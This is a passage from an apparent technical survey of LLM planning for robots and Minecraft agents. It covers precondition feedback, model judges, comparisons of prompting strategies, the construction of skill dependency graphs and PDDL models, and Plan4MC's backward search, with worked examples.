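| "Task failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Names the action that failed | 97.9% | 42.2% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Names the unmet precondition | 98.3% | 42.6% | 100% | 31.7% |
| Names it and shows three sample corrections | 98.6% | 47.0% | 100% | 45.0% |

In VirtualHome, the message "Task failed" was enough to make nearly all plans executable, and naming the unmet precondition added less than one point. Even with the most detailed messages, about half of the plans were executable but didn't complete the task. Naming the cause of the failure made more difference on Spot, but that test covered only 12 combinations of task and room. CAPE's best version, which also changed how the system matched the model's wording to permitted actions, reached 50% on Spot, compared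 with 28.3% for SayCan. The paper reports this as a 76% improvement, which is relative.

CAPE assumes that someone has written down every skill's preconditions and that skills never fail when their preconditions hold. Its most informative messages therefore depend on a formal model of the task, even though the planner receives them as ordinary text.

### Self-criticism and model judges

If there is no program to check a plan, a language model can look for mistakes instead. In Self-Refine, the same model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a short lesson after a failure and keeps it in memory for later attempts. Researchers have also asked models to correct their own knowledge of which items depend on which, a separate problem from finding faults in one plan.

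A critic that is the same model as the planner is likely to make the same factual errors. If a plan wrongly allows two cobblestones for a stone pickaxe, the critic will probably approve it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kaya Stechly and colleagues, in which language models made their plans worse by criticising them, while feedback from a reliable external checker improved the plans.

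*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the evidence in favour of model judges. One model, the judge, reads a sequence of household actions and flags unnecessary or contradictory actions and missing steps. A second model, the planner, revises the sequence, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds. The researchers tested them on 1,408 actions from TEACh, a collection of recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, and compared the flagged errors with those marked by human annotators.

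In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of the actions it flagged were real errors. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% of the errors, and every action it flagged was a real error. A simple rule-based program found 22%. Repeated rounds helped. Gemini 2.5, acting as both judge and planner, found 89% of the errors with 99% precision. Within three rounds, 96.5% of the sequences reached their final form.

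These are good results for a method that needs no rules about the environment, but they don't show that judges can make a model's plans valid. The action sequences came from people, whose mistakes included picking up a remote control while cooking. The paper combines unnecessary and missing steps in one detection rate, so it doesn't show how well judges find the omissions that are so common in models' plans. The study measured whether the judges found errors but didn't run the revised sequences in a simulator.

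A final plan may still contain errors that the judge missed. If a judge has an 89% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, it will find all the errors in a plan with three errors only about 70% of the time. A judge can also introduce errors. When the goal was to set a dinner table, one judge flagged the step for the second plate as a repetition of the first. Deleting that step would leave the table one plate short.

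### A test against hidden rules

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these methods in October 2026. They wrote 50 planning tasks in plain language, including the requirements and effects of every action. A program checked each action against a hidden PDDL model of the task. Three of the five task domains were classics of planning research: stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-handed robot, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The other two, assigning work to computer servers and patients to hospital beds, were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen solutions in training. Forty tasks were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten were impossible.

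The researchers tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with six prompting strategies and three kinds of agent. They ran each combination once on every task, for a total of 1,800 episodes. In the 1,200 offline episodes, the model wrote a complete plan without acting. In the 600 online episodes, it acted one step at a time and could ask to see the current state. An online episode ended as soon as the model chose an inapplicable action.

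The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks. In Tree of Thoughts, the offline strategy that uses the most compute, the model proposes several ways to continue a plan, scores them and keeps the best two. The critic is a second call to the same model to review each action before the agent takes it.

| Method | Tokens per episode | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
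| Direct request | 1,500 | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4,300 | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Step-Back | 3,000 | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Self-Refine | 7,100 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| ReAct (online) | 25,600 | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
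| Reflexion (online) | 28,700 | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| ReAct with a critic (online) | 45,100 | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%. The model solved nine tasks it had failed when asked directly, and failed one it had solved (p = 0.02). But the study made 20 such offline comparisons, and about one in 20 would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance even if no strategy had any effect. After the Holm correction for multiple comparisons, none of the gains was statistically significant.

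The gains are promising but unconfirmed. With only 40 tasks, a strategy had to improve success by at least 25 percentage points to remain significant after the correction, for example by solving ten more tasks and failing none that were solved before. The study therefore couldn't have confirmed a real gain of 20 points. Success also rose by 15 to 20 points for three of the four models when they used step-by-step reasoning, which would be a surprising coincidence if the reasoning had no effect.

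Under every offline strategy, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action, and these plans accounted for 89% of the failures. The models were given the rules, so missing information about the rules can't explain these mistakes. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were rare, unlike in CAPE's VirtualHome results.

Every model did worse acting online than planning offline, and the best online result was 40%. Acting online should have been no harder, because an agent could have used four calls to read the whole task, written a plan and then carried it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that they committed to actions before they had a complete plan. A single inapplicable action ended the episode, so we can learn little from the online results about how well agents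 recover from mistakes, which DEPS and CAPE were built to help with.

The critic had no more information than the agent, because it read the same history and couldn't inspect the state. Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks with or without the critic. Rejected proposals used up the agent's limited number of calls, so the share of episodes on solvable tasks that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% without the critic to 15% with it.

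Models recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes on impossible tasks, or 8.9%. Of the 22 correct refusals offline, 13 were for the same task, in which the robot had no way to pick up any ball. Models wrongly refused in only one of 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks. A prompt that made them more willing to refuse would therefore do little harm at first, but none of the nine methods did this reliably.

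The four models are older ones that weren't trained for long reasoning, so their success rates don't describe the leading models of 2026. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods were designed for such models. The study also left several repairs untested or only partly tested, since the prompts contained no worked examples and Self-Refine was limited to criticising names and formatting. The tasks were text puzzles with no camera images or unreliable skills.

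### The case for fragility

One reason not to rely on prompts is that people usually write the rules in them to fix mistakes they have already seen. In the kitchen study by Lu and colleagues, the instructions to track the state and to check for hazards each reduced mainly the failures they targeted. A prompt with both instructions still doesn't cover other kinds of mistakes. People write prompts this way for stronger models too, and those for GPT-6 Astra have included reminders based on its earlier failures.

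Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, so developers can keep adding rules as they find mistakes. General instructions, such as asking the model to predict each step's effects, can also prevent mistakes that nobody has listed. A formal model can be incomplete too, since it contains only the preconditions its author thought of. But a precondition written once for a skill applies to every plan that uses that skill, including combinations of skills the author never considered.

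Even a well-chosen rule does nothing if the model doesn't follow it. In the kitchen study, models often ignored the one-object rule in their prompt. Inner Monologue sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene, although the prompt listed the objects present. In the October study, the instructions warned that an inapplicable action would end the episode and advised agents to check the state when unsure, but they seldom checked. Prompts can make such mistakes rarer, but they don't reliably prevent them.

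Blocking every inapplicable action requires a correct formal model, which may not exist for an ordinary home. Prompting can reduce mistakes without one, but it doesn't rule them out. A developer may reasonably accept that if a failed plan only means a few seconds' delay and a retry, but a lower error rate is a poor substitute for a guarantee when the robot handles raw meat or hot oil.

Finally, gains from prompting may not carry over to other models or tasks. In the October study, no strategy improved Flash-Lite's success, and step-by-step reasoning cut the share of its plans that were executable from 45% to 27.5%. The classic evidence comes from a study of ReAct, first released as *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) and in its final version as *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati,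 2025). In the original ReAct experiments, Google's PaLM model reached 71% success in ALFWorld, compared with 45% when the examples in the prompt contained actions without thoughts. The later study changed the examples but kept the tasks the same.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
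| ReAct, with thoughts between actions | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with empty encouragement | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| ReAct, with synonyms for objects and places | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| ReAct, with both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

GPT-4 did far better without thoughts, while Claude 3 Opus did better with them. Replacing useful thoughts with phrases like "take a deep breath" slightly helped GPT-4 but badly hurt Claude. Making 36 small wording changes in the examples, such as calling a cabinet a "cupboard", nearly wiped out GPT-3.5 Turbo's success but made little difference to Instruct or Claude. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since the two strongest models attempted only 60 tasks each. Instruct's score with ReAct also changed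 from 44.7% in the first version of the study to 50.7% in the final one.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were largely imitating examples that resembled the task. The last row of the table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because some prompts left out commands the model needed. For tasks that involved heating something, for instance, both examples came from tasks that only involved putting an object somewhere, so the model had to guess the wording of the heating command. In a separate test, the examples contained every command the model needed, but they showed how to put one object in place when the task was to put two there. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate still fell from 52% to 9%.

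These models are now several generations old, and part of the fragility came from output formatting. GPT-4o scored zero in every ALFWorld condition because it added explanations to its commands, and the study's software couldn't read the result. Those scores are weak evidence of how well it plans, but they show that a prompt tuned for one model can fail completely on its successor.

A developer who works with one model on one set of tasks may not need a prompt that works elsewhere, and can measure whether it helps on those tasks. In the October study, step-by-step reasoning used about three times as many tokens as a direct request, and the average offline episode cost less than one cent. However, the developer has to run the tests again for each new model or type of task. Newer models can still benefit a good deal from prompting. GPT-5.4 did in the kitchen study, though nearly half of its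 plans with the longer prompt contained at least one failure.

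## Dependency graphs: what they record and where they come from

A dependency graph stores facts about skills outside the language model, so a program can work out what a plan needs without relying on the model to recall and follow the rules. Developers usually build the graph before the agent's first task and reuse it for every task. They can get the facts by asking a language model, converting a game's own data or extracting them from documents. These methods differ a good deal in how many errors they leave in the graph.

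### One entry and its edges

In Plan4MC, the Minecraft agent that Yuan and colleagues built, each skill has an entry that lists what it consumes, requires and obtains. This is the entry for crafting a stone pickaxe:

| List | Stone pickaxe |
|---|---|
| Consume | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks |
| Require | 1 crafting table nearby |
| Obtain | 1 stone pickaxe |

Consumed and required items are both preconditions. Crafting the pickaxe uses up the cobblestones and sticks but not the table. Some entries also name a tool the agent must hold, such as a wooden pickaxe for mining cobblestone.

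Each item in an entry is also the name of the skill that obtains it, so the entries form a graph. The nodes are skills, and an edge runs from each needed item to the skill that needs it. The edge from cobblestone to stone pickaxe is labeled (3, 1, consume) because making one pickaxe uses up three cobblestones. The edge from planks to sticks is labeled (2, 4, consume) because two planks make four sticks. Skills for finding things, such as a cow, have no incoming edges because they consume and require nothing.

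A program can add up the materials for a whole task by following the edges backwards. The stone pickaxe needs cobblestone, and mining cobblestone needs a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. One batch of four sticks uses two planks and is enough for both pickaxes, and the crafting table takes four planks. The total is nine planks, so the agent needs three logs.

Other researchers arrange the same information differently. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, use items as nodes and store how to obtain each one (mining, crafting or smelting) in a separate memory. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, use goals such as "craft planks" as nodes and attach the tools, materials and results to each one.

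### Scene graphs, knowledge graphs and PDDL

Robots often use a scene graph to record the current state of a room, for example that the cup is in a closed cupboard. This graph changes whenever the robot moves something. A dependency graph records what a skill requires in any room, for example that a cupboard door must be open before the robot can take a cup out. A planner needs both kinds of information.

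A general knowledge graph links related things. GraphRAG, a widely used method for answering questions about documents, builds such a graph from short statements like "logs, crafted into, wooden planks". This statement leaves out the number of logs and planks, and the graph doesn't distinguish what a skill needs from what is merely related to it. When Leung and colleagues applied GraphRAG to a collection of Minecraft documents, the resulting graph had 12,388 nodes and 18,347 edges. Their own goal graph, built from the same documents, had 703 nodes and 1,653 edges.

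A PDDL model can express more than a dependency graph. It describes states with predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of particular objects. Its actions take parameters, so one action for picking up any object from any surface can replace a separate entry for each object. Preconditions can also require that something is false, for example that the robot isn't already holding a bowl. A developer could translate every Plan4MC entry into a version of PDDL that handles numbers, but many PDDL actions have no simple equivalent in Plan4MC's format.

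### Asking a language model

Yuan and colleagues got their entries from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They showed it two sample entries with a line-by-line explanation and then named the skills they wanted, such as wool, beef and diamond. For crafting skills, they used a second prompt with different samples. They checked all the answers against a Minecraft database and found 6 mistakes among 55 skills (11%).

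They corrected the mistakes before running the agent, so their experiments show how well planning works with an accurate graph, not with an uncorrected one from the language model. They list correcting a model that lacks knowledge of its domain as a problem for future work.

Smaller models can do much worse. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, what 75 Minecraft items require. It named the right ingredients for 23% of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right quantities for only 8%. Some of the ingredients it named don't exist in the game, and an agent that trusts such an entry can never obtain the item or anything made from it. The leading models of 2026 probably know Minecraft's recipes far better than either of these models, but the game is unusually well documented, so their accuracy on it is weak evidence of how accurate they would be about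 a factory or a stranger's kitchen.

### Compiling recipes

If the rules already exist as data, a program can convert them into a graph without using a language model. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for Minecraft in *StructAgent*, although their agent is mainly for using desktop computers. They took ingredients and quantities from the game's recipe files. These files don't cover mining or killing animals, so they added a list of such actions from an earlier agent. They also used records of successful runs to match the resulting plans to their test tasks. The graph has 613 items and 848 edges.

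A program used this graph to work out a standard plan for every craftable item in advance. When the agent gets a task, it looks up the item by name and drops the steps its inventory makes unnecessary. The lookup doesn't use a language model, but GPT-4o then receives the standard plan in its prompt and writes the plan the agent follows.

The agent succeeded on 76% of tasks, compared with 59% for an earlier agent, Optimus-1. It did much better on tasks with golden tools (86% against 9%) but worse on stone ones (70% against 92%). The two agents differ in several ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the graph.

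Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of using the graph on 17 iron tasks. In the first, the agent searched its memory of past successes and consulted the graph only if it found nothing there. The memory contained successful stone tasks but no iron ones, so the search always returned a stone plan as the closest match. GPT-4o imitated that plan and stopped at wooden or stone items, and the agent failed all 17 tasks. In the second, the prompt always included the standard plan from the graph, and the agent completed 11. The graph contained the right plan in both conditions, but the agent never consulted it in the first.

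Compiled quantities can also be wrong for the situation. The standard plans were based on the largest amounts an agent might need, so one plan required 11 cobblestones when the agent already had 10 and needed no more. A compiled graph also covers only one version of the game, in this case 1.16.5, so someone has to repeat the work when the rules change.

### Extracting dependencies from documents

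Many useful facts appear only in prose. Leung and colleagues combined 859 recipe files with 514 pages from the Minecraft Wiki, which explain, for example, which pickaxe each ore requires. They split the text into chunks and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the goals in each one, along with their tools, materials and results. A program merged goals with similar names and conditions and added an edge wherever one goal's result matched another's precondition. The extraction cost two or three dollars.

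To plan a task, the system finds the matching goal, collects everything below it in the graph and adds up the materials. A language model turns this into a plan, which a separate controller carries out. The researchers tested the system on 66 tasks, running each one 30 times. They compared it with a model that had only sample plans, with GraphRAG, and with a graph made from the recipe files alone. The table shows success rates for Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model with 90 billion parameters.

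| Task group | Sample plans only | GraphRAG | Recipe graph | Goal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 84% | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Stone | 57% | 38% | 47% | 80% |
| Iron | 20% | 19% | 54% | 74% |
| Gold | 8% | 0% | 6% | 72% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Redstone | 0% | 0% | 12% | 49% |
| Armor | 24% | 27% | 32% | 54% |

GraphRAG used the same documents and extraction model as the goal graph, so its poor results are good evidence that the form of the graph matters. Its searches returned everything connected to an item, which for a stone axe includes many other things made of stone. The goal graph differs from the recipe graph in form and also contains more facts, so either difference could explain the gap between their results. With Gemma 3, a smaller model, the goal graph again did best on the harder tasks, but the recipe graph did just as well on the wood and stone tasks.

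The plans for a diamond axe show what went wrong. An agent that starts with nothing has to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes before it can mine diamonds. The three pickaxes and the axe need two sticks each. The goal graph led to a plan with exactly eight sticks and 11 cobblestones, three for the stone pickaxe and eight for the furnace. With sample plans only, the model made four sticks, and with GraphRAG it made three, so both agents ran short and had to replan. The recipe graph led to the right number of sticks, but the model added an unnecessary step to "smelt diamond". A player who mines diamond ore with an iron pickaxe gets the diamond directly, although Minecraft also has a recipe for smelting the ore.

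Leung and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt and scored the written plans without running them. With no help from the graph, 26% to 32% of the plans could reach the goal, depending on the model. Showing the model the tree of goals didn't reliably help, as scores ranged from 14% to 37%. Giving it only the list of materials and tools raised the scores to 95% to 97%, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a program do the arithmetic. However, the researchers scored the plans against the goal graph, so a plan that copied an error from the graph would have counted as correct.

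They also rebuilt the graph after a language model rewrote the recipes as ordinary prose. The share of plans that could reach the goal fell from 100% to 97% with Llama and from 83% to 66% with Gemma. Some entries in the new graph left out the fuel for smelting, and others overstated how much a mining step yields.

### Having a model write PDDL

Some projects ask a language model to write a full PDDL model of the task. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) defined the usual test, in which researchers describe a known domain in words, have the language model reconstruct the PDDL file, and compare the result with the original.

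Language models often fail to write a valid domain file in one attempt. In *PSALM-V* (2025), neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 ever did. One missing parameter can make a file unusable, so the system in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) drafts the file and then repairs it in stages.

The system receives each action's name, the types of object it involves and a short description of what it changes. A program extracts relations from the description, such as "robot, at, room", and looks up the words in two dictionaries of meaning. The language model then writes one action at a time. A rule-based program checks the syntax, and a model checks for inconsistencies, such as two names for the same predicate. Once all the actions are written, the system runs standard planning programs on one sample problem. If none of them finds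 a plan, two copies of the model exchange messages about what went wrong, and the system revises the file, for up to three rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished files on ten problems in each of ten classic planning domains. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, planners solved 95% of the problems, compared with 53% when the model wrote the file in one attempt and 86% when it reasoned step by step first. With GPT-5-mini, the figures were 93%, 71% and 84%.

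The hardest domain was Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks. Its actions have 109 preconditions and effects in all, compared with 14 in the simplest domain. The system solved 47% of the Barman problems with DeepSeek and 33% with GPT-5-mini, and every other method solved none. GPT-5-mini's files contained 93% of the true preconditions and 92% of the true effects but still failed on most problems. Some faults appeared only when actions were combined. Without feedback from planning programs, GPT-5-mini's success on Barman fell from 33% to 7%.

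A problem counted as solved if a planner found a plan under the generated rules. This test is lenient because leaving out a precondition makes plans easier to find, even if a robot couldn't carry them out. The files contained at least 98% of the true preconditions on average, so this probably didn't happen often, but the remaining omissions could have raised the scores.

Writing a model of a place while exploring it is harder still. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) had models write and revise PDDL files as they moved through a text game in search of a coin. From the smallest version of the game to the largest, success fell from 70% to 30% with GPT-4.1 and from 55% to 30% with DeepSeek-R1, in 20 trials each.

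One advantage of a formal model, even an imperfect one, is that the planner can report failure. *NL2Plan* (2024), a system that builds PDDL from short descriptions, returned "No plan found" in two of its five failures but gave no such warning in the other three. When a language model that plans directly fails, it usually returns a bad plan.

### Single facts and whole plans

The main argument for building a graph is that single facts are easier to get from a language model, and easier to check, than whole plans. The ingredients of a stone pickaxe don't depend on what the agent is carrying, and anyone can look them up in a list of recipes. But whether a 100-step plan is correct depends on the starting inventory and on how all the steps fit together. Yuan and colleagues used the same 55 entries for all their test tasks, and these stay correct when the starting supplies change.

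Some evidence for this comes from outside Minecraft. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of formal planning questions, larger models were better at judging single transitions but not at reasoning about everything that could follow. With a graph, the language model supplies only the kind of knowledge that improves with scale, and a program does the rest.

But a wrong entry in a graph can affect every plan that uses it, so an error rate that is tolerable for single facts can ruin many long plans. Yuan and colleagues corrected six wrong entries among their 55. If they hadn't, and if the errors were scattered at random and each spoiled any plan that used it, a plan with seven different skills would avoid all six about 42% of the time, and one with 16, as for the iron pickaxe, only 11% of the time. The real figures would probably be better, because a model is more likely to be wrong about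 rare items than about common ones like planks.

The damage also depends on which entry is wrong, since an error in the entry for sticks affects almost every tool, while one for item frames affects little else. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving agents a graph that was correct for ordinary Minecraft and then changing the rules of a text version of the game. Agents that couldn't correct their graphs failed to obtain many of the 67 target items. When the change affected the stone and iron pickaxes, they also couldn't obtain anything that depends on those tools.

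Replanning doesn't solve this problem, because every new plan comes from the same graph. If the graph lists two cobblestones for a stone pickaxe instead of three, the agent will keep trying to craft it with two. Listing four would only make the agent mine one more cobblestone than it needs. A developer who is unsure of a quantity should therefore usually guess high.

An agent can revise its graph from experience, but only for skills it tries. In *PillagerBench* (2025), an agent for team games in Minecraft started with a graph from a language model and refined it over 20 episodes. Most of the remaining errors were probably in the original graph and went uncorrected because the agent never chose the actions that would have exposed them.

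On balance, the argument for single facts is sound when someone can check them against a reliable source, because correcting an entry repairs every plan that uses it, while correcting a plan repairs only that plan. Without such a source, a language model's mistake becomes a fixed rule, and the agent will repeat it more consistently than the model would have.

### Where the format strains

Plan4MC's format works best when each item has one recipe with fixed quantities, which is often not the case even in Minecraft. Every item listed in an entry is required, so the format can't directly record that either coal or planks will work as fuel. Yuan and colleagues avoided the problem by telling ChatGPT that the fuel is always one plank. Their graph is correct but incomplete, so an agent with plenty of coal and no wood would go looking for a tree.

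Some alternatives are easy to merge into one node. The crafting tasks in *GATE* (2025) count any kind of plank, such as dark oak, as "planks". Similarly, mining cobblestone requires at least a wooden pickaxe, and a program can accept any better pickaxe if someone adds a rule for it. Merging doesn't work when the routes have nothing in common. *EviCraft* (2026) reads recipes, loot tables and world-generation rules from the game's data and finds that a player can craft a book or take one from a chest. To record both routes, a graph needs separate nodes for items and for ways of obtaining them, so that an item requires any one of its routes and a route requires all of its ingredients.

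Conversions that run both ways create loops. Nine iron ingots make an iron block, and the block turns back into nine ingots. Yuan and colleagues describe Minecraft's skills as an acyclic graph, meaning no path leads back to its start, but this holds only if the graph leaves out one direction of each two-way conversion. A program that follows both directions could go from ingots to blocks and back forever. Leung and colleagues cut these loops because an agent with an empty inventory can't gain anything from them. That is reasonable for their tasks, but an agent that starts with an iron block and needs ingots has to use the edge from block to ingots.

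The format handles by-products better, because an entry can list several obtained items and Plan4MC's planner adds any extras to the agent's expected inventory. ChatGPT's entry for beef lists only beef, although a cow can also drop leather, so an agent that needed both would plan to kill a second cow. Amounts are harder to record, because a cow drops a random number of each item and sometimes no leather. Any fixed number in the graph is a guess, so the agent has to check its inventory afterwards.

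The format treats a required tool as permanent, but a wooden pickaxe in Minecraft breaks after 59 uses. This does not affect the diamond axe plan, in which the agent mines only 11 cobblestones with the wooden pickaxe, but a plan for a stone house would include too few pickaxes. A developer could count uses instead of tools, so that making a pickaxe adds 59 uses and mining a block subtracts one.

A dependency graph records what an agent needs but not where it will be, so conditions that depend on location cause more trouble. Plan4MC treats "crafting table nearby" as an item, but its graph has no entry showing that walking away removes it. If the agent places a table and then leaves to look for stone, the condition becomes false even though no skill has consumed the item. Plan4MC handles this by checking what is nearby after every skill. Wu and colleagues list the same problem among the five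 ways their Minecraft agent failed. It placed a table, wandered off and couldn't get back to it. *PillagerBench* reports a broader limit. Its graphs track only inventories, so they miss the state of blocks, the behaviour of animals and monsters, and anything that depends on place or time.

### Household tasks

Kitchen tasks depend mostly on the state of things, such as whether the cupboard is open, the board is clean or the robot has a free hand. A dependency graph can be made to represent these conditions as items that actions consume and produce. Picking up a bowl could consume a "free hand", and putting it down could give the hand back. Cutting raw chicken could consume a "clean board", and washing the board could restore it. But the graph then has loops almost everywhere, since a robot frees its hand by putting down something it needed a free hand to pick up. PDDL suits these tasks better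 because a planner works with complete states and can tell whether the hand is free at each point.

The facts are also harder to find. Leung and colleagues suggest that cooking, manufacturing and repair manuals have enough structure for their method, but they expect less benefit where knowledge is missing or implicit. Household knowledge is often implicit, as the need for fuel was in the prose recipes in the Minecraft test. A home also has no equivalent of the Minecraft database, so either a person has to judge each entry or the robot has to find the mistakes by trial and error.

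Even a correct model of the household covers only what its author chose to describe. If someone asks for a "cosy" living room and no predicate comes close to that, the right response is to say that the request can't be expressed. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports cases in which language models wrote a formal goal even though the domain couldn't express the request or made it impossible to achieve. A planner given such a goal may search for a plan that doesn't exist, or find a valid plan for something the user didn't ask for.

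## Searching a skill graph for a plan

A dependency graph lists what each skill needs, but an agent also has to know which skill to use now. Plan4MC chooses it with a short search program that starts at the goal and follows the graph backwards until it reaches things the agent can go and find. Yuan and colleagues used the language model only to build the graph, not to search it. That was unusual at the time. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies that combine language models with reinforcement learning. Four of them used a language model to plan over separately trained skills, and the review lists only Plan4MC among those four as having no language feedback.

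### From the goal backwards

The method is a depth-first search, meaning that the program follows one requirement all the way down to raw materials before it turns to the next. As it goes, it keeps a ledger of the items the agent will have free at that point in the plan. The ledger starts out as the agent's real inventory. To plan for a skill, the program does the following:

1. It takes the skill's needs one at a time, with their quantities.
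2. If the ledger covers a need, the program crosses off whatever the skill will consume. Tools and other items that the skill only requires stay on the ledger.
3. If the ledger falls short, the program applies this same procedure to the skill that produces the missing item, as many times as it takes to make up the shortage. It enters any surplus in the ledger.
4. Once it has dealt with every need, it appends the skill to the plan.

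Suppose a skill needs one plank and the ledger has none. The program adds three steps to the plan: find a tree, harvest a log and craft planks. One log makes four planks, so the other three go into the ledger for later skills. The search stops at skills for finding things, which have no requirements, and it can't run forever because the graph has no loops.

After any skill other than crafting, the program deletes every "nearby" item from the ledger, because the agent may have moved. Finding a tree, for example, may take it a long way from its crafting table. Crafting doesn't move the agent, so a table that was nearby stays nearby.

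Plan4MC's planning is a search only in a weak sense, because each item in its graph has one recipe and the program never has to choose between alternatives or undo a bad choice. The process is closer to expanding a list of required items, and it takes very little computing time.

### One skill at a time

The program produces a complete plan, but Plan4MC uses only the first skill. The controller runs that skill for a limited time, then Plan4MC reads the agent's inventory and surroundings and searches again from the new state. This repeats until the agent has the goal item or runs out of time.

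Yuan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an episode in which the agent had to craft a bed. An attempt to harvest wool failed partway through, and the next search put "find a sheep" back at the start of the plan. Retrying the failed skill wouldn't have worked without a sheep in reach. The search needed no rule for escaped sheep, because it plans from the agent's current state, which here was too little wool and no sheep nearby.

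Searching again after every skill is practical because the search doesn't call a language model. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025) describes later agents that also break tasks down recursively over a graph. It estimates that a planner that asks a language model for each subtask in turn needs at least one call for every node on the critical path through the graph.

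However, the loop uses only what the agent carries and what is nearby, so an agent that leaves its table behind a hill will make another one. It also doesn't account for how often each skill works, so if a skill keeps failing and nothing else changes, every new search will pick the same skill until time runs out.

### A stone pickaxe from bare hands

As the previous section showed, a stone pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe needed to mine its three cobblestones, and one crafting table take nine planks in total, which requires three logs. The plan from the search uses slightly more wood, and the rows near the end of the table show why. "Free" items in the table are ones the program hasn't set aside for another skill.

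| Steps | Skills added to the plan | Purpose | Free planks | Free sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Find a tree, harvest a log, craft planks | 3 planks for the wooden pickaxe | 1 | 0 |
| 4–7 | Find a tree, harvest a log, craft planks, craft sticks | 2 sticks for the wooden pickaxe | 3 | 2 |
| 8–12 | Find a tree, harvest a log, craft planks, craft a table, place it | A table for the wooden pickaxe | 3 | 2 |
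| 13 | Craft the wooden pickaxe | A tool for mining stone | 3 | 2 |
| 14–19 | Find stone and mine it, three times over | 3 cobblestones | 3 | 2 |
| 20–24 | Find a tree, harvest a log, craft planks, craft a table, place it | A table for the stone pickaxe | 3 | 0 |
| 25 | Craft the stone pickaxe | The goal | 3 | 0 |

The program sets aside three planks from the first log, which leaves one. Sticks take two planks, so the agent needs a second log. That log yields four more planks, which leaves three after the agent makes the sticks. The table takes four, so the agent needs a third log.

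After step 13, the agent has used nine planks and has three planks and two sticks left. Those two sticks are for the stone pickaxe, so the stick count drops to zero before step 20. If the table were still nearby, the agent could craft the stone pickaxe straight after mining, and the plan would take 20 steps and use three logs.

But finding and mining stone are not crafting skills, so the program has deleted the table from the ledger. It plans a second table, which takes four more planks. Only three are free, so the agent has to fetch a fourth log. The full plan uses 13 planks.

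The step counts Yuan and colleagues publish for their test tasks also include steps for making second tables. For example, their initial plan for making and placing a furnace, starting with ten logs, has 28 steps. The procedure above gives 28 steps if the agent makes a second table after mining, and 25 if it doesn't.

In practice, replanning can remove the second table from the plan. If the agent finds stone close to the first table, that table will still be nearby when the agent searches again after getting its third cobblestone, so the new plan will go straight to the last step.

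### What the search guarantees

Yuan and colleagues state that the resulting list of skills is "ensured to be executable and target-reaching", meaning that the plan is valid. The program adds a skill only after arranging for everything the skill needs, so each skill is applicable when its turn comes. It adds the skill that produces the goal item last, so the plan ends with the goal reached. Because the program has no random element, it always returns the same plan for the same graph and starting state.

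This guarantee holds only if the graph is correct, the ledger starts from the agent's true state, and the yields are known in advance. Plan4MC reads the exact inventory from the simulator and detects nearby objects with simulated lidar, which measures distances in the scene. A household robot has to work out from camera images whether a drawer is empty. A plan that counts on two pieces of beef from one cow may fall short if the cow yields only one.

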